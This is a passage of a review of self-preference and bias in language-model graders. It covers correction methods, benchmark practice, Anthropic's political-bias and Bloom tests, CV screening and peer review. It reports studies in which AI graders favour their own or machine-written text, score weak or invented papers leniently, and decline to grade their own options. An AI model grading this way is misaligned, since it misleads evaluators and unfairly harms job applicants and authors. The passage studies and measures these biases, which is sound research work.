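The labels marking pairs as equal also come only from GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores differed from each other by more than 0.25 on about half the responses. When three experts sorted 1,000 responses into groups of equal quality, their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs for this check. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's writing, Claude would be right to prefer the rival response in an "equal" pair.

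The remedy is to have the grader pick a winner on each of the five qualities separately and let the majority decide. Across four models with high bias, this cut the bias by an average of 31.5%. LongCat accounts for much of that, since its bias fell 69.9%, to about 9 points. The other three improved by an average of 19% if the 31.5% is an average of the four models' percentages, or 10% if it is the fall in their average bias. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes slightly increased the bias.

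The measured bias could also fall, by the formula above, if the new prompt made more close verdicts flip when the order of the responses is swapped. That would lower C, and with it the measured bias, even if the grader were as partial as before. Yang and colleagues checked that the graders still recognised clearly better responses, but those easy pairs would not reveal more flipping on close ones. The prompt is easy to try, but a developer who uses it should also check how often the verdicts flip.

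### Pulling graders towards their average

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the ratings that graders produce from pairwise comparisons. It starts from Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. A small neural network compares both responses with the grader's own answer to the question, then sets how far the result moves the ratings. It can also turn a clear win into a partial one. The network is trained without human labels, by bringing each grader's ratings closer to the average across all graders.

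Ten models served as both graders and candidates. The researchers trained the network on 500 prompts and tested it on 100 new ones for which they had human preferences.

| Method | Average spread between graders' ratings | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, one grader at a time | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the grader's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Plain average of all ten graders | – | 0.89 |

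UDA also reduced self-preference relative to the other graders. Before the correction, models rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the other graders' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

The third row shows why agreement is a poor goal in itself. Without information about the grader's own answer, the network brought the graders even closer together, but their ratings matched human preferences less well than with no correction. The full method did better, so the comparison with the grader's own answer seems to help the network find real bias. The plain average did better still, so a developer who already runs ten graders would be better off averaging them. UDA would be more useful to someone who trains the network once and then runs a single grader, though that grader would still have to answer every question itself.

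Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version, in which each grader's error moves part of the way towards the average error. The theorem guarantees only that the total size of the errors will not rise. For example, if three graders' errors are +6, 0 and −3 points, the average is +1. Moving each error halfway towards the average gives +3.5, +0.5 and −1, and the total falls from 9 to 5. If the errors are +6, 0 and +3 instead, the average is +3, and moving halfway gives +4.5, +1.5 and +3. The total is still 9, and the one accurate grader has become biased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most graders share.

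### Changing the grader's activations

Developers can change how an open-weight grader behaves by altering its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. They do this by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B, which chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. A panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which summary was better.

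The researchers made one kind of vector by averaging the difference between activations during unbiased and biased verdicts, and another by optimising a vector to reverse biased verdicts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the panel's choices. The table gives the share of verdicts each method changed. A good remedy would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two.

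| Method | Unearned votes for itself | Earned votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's votes for its own summaries, whether or not those votes were deserved, and left most of its votes for GPT-3.5's unchanged. They mostly replaced a preference for its own summaries with a preference for GPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the undeserved votes but reversed far fewer of the correct ones.

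Even the 97% may not be an improvement. People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% of those in the first column, the supposed cases of unearned self-preference. Reversing the votes in those cases brings Llama closer to the panel and, if anything, further from people. Roytburg and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, later developed the evaluator quality baseline to separate unearned self-preference from ordinary poor grading.

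### A second model that flags biased verdicts

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) leaves the grader unchanged and trains a smaller model to check its verdicts. This detector takes the question, the responses and the verdict, generates an analysis, and classifies whether the verdict looks biased. If it does, the grader receives the analysis and decides again.

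To train the detector, the researchers planted biases in questions with known preferred answers. They cut the right answer down to its final result, swapped the order of the responses, claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong one, or gave the right one a gloomy tone. They counted a verdict as biased if the change made the grader switch from the right answer to the wrong one. The detector learned from these known errors instead of from other graders' average opinion.

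A detector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of eight graders on the planted biases by an average of 18.5 points. On two outside benchmarks it raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, although a detector with 14 billion parameters raised it by 5 to 11. The check took about 1.5 seconds and cost a quarter of a cent per verdict.

The study did not test self-preference, which is harder to introduce without changing a response's quality. The detector may also add its own biases. The researchers built it from models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it would not be neutral when checking verdicts on DeepSeek's models.

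### Anchoring grades in a rubric

A rubric with an official answer gives the grader an outside standard before it assigns a score. In Lin's exam study from August 2026, neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers when it graded with the full rubric. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders only 0.2%. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but earned no more marks for it.

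Sonnet's answers led Luna's by 0.012 of full marks when Luna graded and by 0.003 when Sonnet graded. Subtracting the first lead from the second cancels out the graders' strictness and the quality of the answers, leaving −0.009, the sum of the two models' self-preferences. The sum would be about the same if Luna favoured its own answers by 0.03 and Sonnet marked its own down by 0.04. Lin also cautions that, with only one model per family, the study can't separate self-preference from the identity of the model, so it does not rule out the bias in general.

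Other studies have found self-preference under rubrics, including one by Pombal and colleagues that used criteria a program could check. The rubrics differ in how much they leave to the grader. In Lin's study, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the official answer remained. With the coding rubrics, the graders had to work out whether a program would pass a test, and many of the medical criteria required judgement, so in both cases the grader's own beliefs could affect the result more.

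The studies also measured different things. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that a response had failed, where undeserved credit is easiest to see. Lin averaged over all marks, and the answers earned about 87% of them. If a grader wrongly restored an extra tenth of the marks its own answers had lost, their average score would rise by only 0.013 out of 1, which a study of 24 questions could easily miss. A better test would measure this leniency on failed criteria, with and without the official answer.

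Rubrics made little difference to essay scores. The six sets of essays scored within 0.04 of each other whether the graders had a detailed rubric or no guidance. A grader that gives every essay nearly the same mark has little room to show favouritism, but it also can't rank the writers.

### Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

Developers can use human labels to estimate a grader's errors and remove them from the final score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The correction applies when the grader marks each answer as right or wrong.

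People first label a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. The sample gives q₁, the share of right answers that the grader passes, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the candidate's true accuracy is θ, the grader will pass a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

which rearranges to

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose people label 200 of a candidate's answers and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The grader passed 108 of the right ones, so q₁ = 0.9, and failed 56 of the wrong ones, so q₀ = 0.7. The grader then grades 1,000 more answers and passes 660. The corrected accuracy is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60, six percentage points below the raw score.

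The interval has to widen too, because q₁ and q₀ are only estimates. With n answers in the large set, and m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the sample, the variance is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

In this example, the correction gives 60%, plus or minus 10 points. The raw score would have been 66%, plus or minus 3 points, a narrower range that excludes the true value.

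Suppose a second candidate is the grader's own model. It is also right 60% of the time, but the grader passes 50% of its wrong answers, compared with 30% of the first candidate's. Its raw score is 74%, a false lead of 8 points. Correcting that score with the first candidate's error rates gives (0.74 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.73, which increases the false lead to 13 points. Correcting it with error rates from a labelled sample of the second candidate's own answers, where q₀ = 0.5, gives (0.74 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.60, which removes the lead.

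Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing a correction between candidates can reverse a comparison. In a case study with maths and biology questions, a shared correction favoured the less accurate of two models with high confidence. On biology, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.18 when Gemma 4 graded Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 when it graded Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large had a similar gap, at 0.09 and 0.38, so Gemma 4's gap is not clear evidence of family preference. A separate sample for each candidate corrects for such differences whatever their cause.

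Lee and colleagues point out that their correction still works if the share of right answers changes between the sample and the large set. This requires the grader's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is right, a condition that self-preference violates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a related method, one version of which lets error rates vary between groups of outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the estimated error rates in a statistical test that limits false positives.

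With a sample of human labels for each candidate, these methods can remove self-preference from an average score, to the extent that the labels are correct. They don't identify which individual verdicts were wrong, so they suit benchmarks better than training, where each verdict becomes a reward.

### How many human labels a grader can save

In the example, the 200 human labels would have been more precise without the grader. They give 60%, plus or minus 7 points, compared with 10 for the corrected score. A method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of the sample:

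estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the large set − grader's average on the sample).

The developer chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. In the example, this narrows the interval to about 5.6 points either way, as if people had labelled 295 answers instead of 200.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better under their assumptions. However many answers the grader marks, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the human ones. Their main theorem says that

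if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ accuracy, then ρ² ≤ 0.5,

where agreement is how often the grader's marks match the human ones, and accuracy is how often the candidate is right. The labels are then worth at most twice as much, so a grader no more capable than the candidate can save at most half of them.

For example, suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader judges 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, the grader fails all ten wrong answers and mistakenly fails ten right ones. Then only half of the answers it fails are wrong, and people still have to find out which half.

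The theorem assumes that each answer is marked either right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the method uses no information about the questions except the two sets of marks. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version for graders that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit is looser when grading is easier than answering. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could save up to three quarters of the labels.

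In practice, the savings are often smaller. In the worked example, the grader judges 82% of answers correctly and the candidate gets only 60% right, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. Even so, the grader could save at most 38% of the labels. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with right-or-wrong marks on MMLU and MT-Bench, graders saved more than half the labels only when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

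Grading without human labels is riskiest for the strongest candidates. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where every candidate answers correctly whenever the grader does, and also on some questions the grader gets wrong. Using the grader's answers as the key then exactly reverses the candidates' ranking, because each extra correct answer counts as a mistake.

The number of labels needed grows with the number of candidates, since each needs its own sample. At 200 labels each, ranking 25 models would take 5,000. A developer who can't collect that many could label answers from only the models whose order matters most, and should include any that are related to the grader.

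## Graders in use: benchmarks, developers' reports and decisions about people

Collecting human labels for every candidate is slow, so the people who run public benchmarks mostly protect their scores through their choice of grader. But several have chosen a grader that is also ranked on the benchmark, or is related to models that are. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked its own GPT-4 grader, and HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, originally used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The newer K-Bench and DistressBench also rank some of their graders, but they use panels and report enough detail for readers to estimate the effect of the overlap.

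Fixing an older benchmark is harder, because an operator who replaces the grader has to regrade every earlier entry. That is probably one reason outdated graders stay in use.

### A developer's model grading its sibling

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political even-handedness in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers and those of Claude Opus 4.1 and four models from other developers. The six models answered 1,350 pairs of requests for help, and the two requests in each pair came from opposing political sides. Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

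To check the grader, Anthropic had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a sample of the same material. The table compares their grades with Sonnet's.

| Agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a pair, even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of the models' scores, even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

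Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the grader.

The figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Most pairs passed, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. The correlation for even-handedness depends heavily on Llama 4, whose low score accounts for nearly four fifths of the variance among the six published scores. Two graders' scores could therefore correlate well if both put Llama 4 last, even if they ordered the other models differently. Anthropic also lowered Claude's cut-off for opposing views from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's verdicts, which accounts for some of the agreement on that measure.

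None of these figures measures favouritism directly. Sonnet 4.5 finished five points ahead of GPT-5, and a 92% agreement rate is compatible with a bias of that size. A fixed-response comparison would show whether Claude's lead shrinks when GPT-5 grades the same responses. Some indirect evidence points against a strong bias. Claude scored two rivals above itself, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4 rather than about either company's own model.

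The disagreement over Llama 4 came from different readings of the instructions. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got the better arguments. Claude marked such pairs as failing, which seems closer to the written standard of similar depth and evidence for both sides. But Anthropic trains Claude towards its own idea of balance, so a Claude grader may reward Claude's answers even if it can't tell who wrote them. A second grader from another company is a good check on this, and would be more useful if developers published its score for each candidate.

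### A test for self-preference, graded by a relative

Anthropic also tests its models for self-preference. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which one model invents scenarios, plays them out with the model under test, and grades the transcripts from 1 to 10 for a chosen behaviour. In the self-preference scenarios, the tested model picks the best of several options of similar quality, one of which is labelled as coming from that model. The result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher.

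Gupta and colleagues ran this test on 16 models, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator. In a closer study of four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, and the ranking matched the one in Sonnet 4.5's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Like the experiments by Chae and colleagues, the test measures the response to a label, so a model could pass it and still favour its own unlabelled text.

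Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the four models in the closer study, and it had access to the identity of the model it was testing, so it was in effect judging its own bias. The ranking also varied with the evaluator's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured its stability with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples, but only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluator reasoned, which is too low to distinguish from chance with four models. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every configuration, so that result is firmer than the order of the other three.

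Opus 4.1's scores correlated with human labels at 0.86, the highest correlation of any model tried as a grader. This check covered 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours, about three each, so it provides little evidence about self-preference. The developers had also refined the grading prompts using mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which gave those two models an advantage.

More reasoning reduced self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. This happened because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose the other options more evenly. Declining is sensible for an adviser, but a benchmark that uses such a grader needs a substitute to supply the missing grades.

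### A shared taste for machine-written text

Outside benchmarks, a grader often compares a model's writing with a person's. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested such comparisons with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The same five models then read the person's description of an item alongside a model's, in both orders, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants did a similar task without knowing who had written what.

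In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) also tested whether a model favoured its own descriptions more than the other models did. The data allowed this because they form a crossed design, in which every model judged every other model's text. The calculation removes each writer's general appeal and each grader's general liking for machine text, leaving the extra preference for a model's own text.

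| Item | People choosing GPT-4's text over a person's | Models choosing GPT-4's text over a person's | Extra preference for own text, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | +1.3 points |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | −1.0 points |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | +5.4 points |

The models favored machine-written product descriptions far more than people did, but showed little preference for their own over other models'. To test the last column, Żatuchin recalculated the premium under all 120 ways of pairing the five graders with the five writers. With the three sets combined, the true pairing gave a premium of 1.9 points, and 17 of the 120 pairings gave one at least as large. The design would have detected a premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The film result is the least certain, because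 the same grader gave quite different results on repeated runs.

Position bias could have produced a false result here. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to mark down its own product descriptions by 19.5 points relative to those of the other models. But it had chosen by position in 72% of the pairs that included its own text, compared with 26% of the rest. Choosing by position pulled its apparent preference towards 50%. Among the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, the difference was +1.9 points.

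Żatuchin applied the same calculation to an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), where models answered questions from a retrieved passage and a generated one. There the premium for a model's own passage was 14.8 points. A passage that a model writes to answer a question also contains what the model believes, so this result mixes self-preference with own-answer leakage. The product descriptions avoid the problem, because both versions describe the same item. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest. The calculations use the original study's public data.)

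The human side of the comparison is weaker because only six people judged each set of items, and they were research assistants rather than shoppers. Their preferences might not match those of real customers, but a 53-point difference on products is too large to blame on a slightly unrepresentative group. All five models are also old.

If the pattern holds for newer models, a disjoint evaluator won't protect human writers. All five graders chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, so an operator who replaced one grader with another would have removed any self-preference but kept nearly all the preference for machine text.

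### Screening job applications

Job applicants use language models to write their CVs, and some employers use language models to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people wrote before such tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and picked the stronger one. The facts about the applicant stayed the same, so in principle the two summaries differed only in presentation.

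Xu and colleagues define the bias as the share of choices for the model's own summary minus the share for the person's. After controlling for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV, they found a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points in the five larger models they highlight. GPT-4o's bias of 82 points means that if the two summaries scored the same on these controls, it would choose its own 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

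Part of this preference could be deserved, because the controls only approximate quality. Some of the human summaries were too poor to compare fairly, and the shortest had three words. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to compare summaries without knowing the source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries when the people had preferred the human version. However, each person judged only 30 pairs, and judged them on clarity and fluency rather than deciding whom to interview.

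The models' preference for their own summaries was much smaller and less consistent when the alternative was another model's summary rather than a person's. With the statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama's and 12 points over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of the three showed a statistically significant self-preference when human choices were the standard. This fits Żatuchin's result. Most of the apparent self-preference in the comparison with human-written summaries is probably a preference for machine-written text in general.

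The best-known result in Xu and colleagues' study comes from simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. For each shortlist, a model chose four summaries from five written by humans and its own versions of the same five. They report that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those who wrote their own summaries. The simulation had no applicants who used a different model, so it doesn't show that anyone needs to guess which model the employer uses. The size of the advantage is also unclear. In the occupation where it was largest, machine-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four places if the 60% is a relative increase, but more than three if it is a difference in percentage points, as elsewhere in the study.

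Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the CV. The second was a majority vote with two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table gives the bias in points, and its last row shows the calculated bias if two coin tosses replaced the small models.

| Remedy | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
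| None | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Vote with two coin tosses | 41 | 40 | 36 |

The last row follows from simple arithmetic. If the large model picks its own text with probability p, the panel picks that text with probability ¾p + ¼(1 − p), which halves the bias. Random voting would therefore produce most of the improvement seen with the small models. It would also halve the large model's ability to favour the better applicant, so an employer should check whether a panel still recognises strong CVs before using it to reduce bias.

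The instruction takes fewer resources and greatly reduced Llama's bias, although an instruction to be impartial had no effect in the preference-leakage tests. The instruction given to Llama may have worked partly by mentioning AI authorship, which could make a model mark down polished text. In that case the bias would fall even if the grader gave no more weight to the applicant's record.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring quality. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses generated pairs of CVs in which the candidates are either equally qualified or one is better qualified by design. Many models scored below 0.95 for choosing the better candidate, and they struggled to treat equal candidates as equal. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, built profiles at set levels of competence,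 presented each one in several ways, and discarded any version that changed the evidence. The decisions of six open-weight models still depended on the presentation, even when the models were fairly good at identifying stronger candidates. Neither study was designed to test self-preference, but adding a version written by the grader to the presentations would test it on candidates whose quality is known.

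A study of an employer's system would also need its prompt. Xu and colleagues wrote a general prompt that named no job and included only the two summaries. A real screener probably receives the whole CV and a job description, which would give it more than style to judge by. An employer could also leave out the opening summary, since the other sections hold most of the checkable facts. However, applicants can have a model polish those sections too.

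### Reviewing scientific papers

Peer review offers evidence from real decisions. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and called a text "assisted" if the estimate exceeded 15%. The table gives average ratings at one conference, ICLR, where scores run from 1 to 10.

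| | Review without detected assistance | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected assistance | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Assisted reviews gave higher scores to every kind of paper, but they seemed to give assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. Sharma and colleagues also compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, which holds the paper's quality constant. The extra for assisted papers fell to 0.096 points and was no longer clearly different from zero (p = 0.058).

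Their explanation is that assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, and that assisted papers are more often weak. They also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, and it rated nearly every paper 6 or 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the average human ratings in the table by 1.38 points for unassisted papers and 2.35 for assisted ones, so it would appear to favour assisted papers by 0.97 points. GPT-4o's apparent favouritism was 0.625 points, and it disappeared among accepted papers.

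These analyses don't fully rule out favouritism. One of them still found about 0.5 extra points for papers of middling quality, and the comparison within papers had only about 65 assisted papers in each of the two middle groups. The measure of quality was a single human review, and human reviewers might mark down prose that sounds machine-written. The data also describe people who used a model in unknown ways, with unknown prompts, and who chose the final rating themselves. When GPT-4o alone made the final recommendation on 230 papers, it accepted 19%, compared with 47% in reality, whereas human decision-makers whose reports showed signs of AI assistance were somewhat more likely than others to accept a paper with the same reviews.

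*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did not study real decisions, which allowed it to control the reviewer, and it tested much newer graders. The study took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 write a matching paper on the topic of each. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed all 200 papers. Every reviewer scored the machine-written papers higher, by 0.33 points with GPT-5.5, 0.17 with DeepSeek and 0.14 with Gemini. The gap was larger with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek models wrote the papers, which again suggests that models from different families share preferences.

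The system that wrote the machine-written papers ran no experiments. It made up plausible results, with improvements no larger than those in the matching human paper. Real research therefore lost to invented findings, which a reviewer who sees only the text can't easily detect.

As a check, 13 people with graduate training compared the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33%. The reviewers were most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so the result shows that some large leads were undeserved, but it doesn't give the average error.

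Authors can also raise their scores through rewriting alone. Li, Gu and colleagues found that having a model polish 40% of a human paper raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, close to their acceptance threshold of 6. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.45 points from a single automated rewrite of 60 papers. The gains were larger with GPT reviewers than with Claude reviewers, which the paper attributes to self-preference, but GPT models may respond more to polish. Separating these explanations would require checking whether each reviewer responds most to rewrites by models in its own family.

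The three models that acted as reviewers in the simulation also shared a preference unrelated to authorship. Li, Gu and colleagues matched papers about the failures and risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human score. All three models scored the papers about failures and risks lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points.
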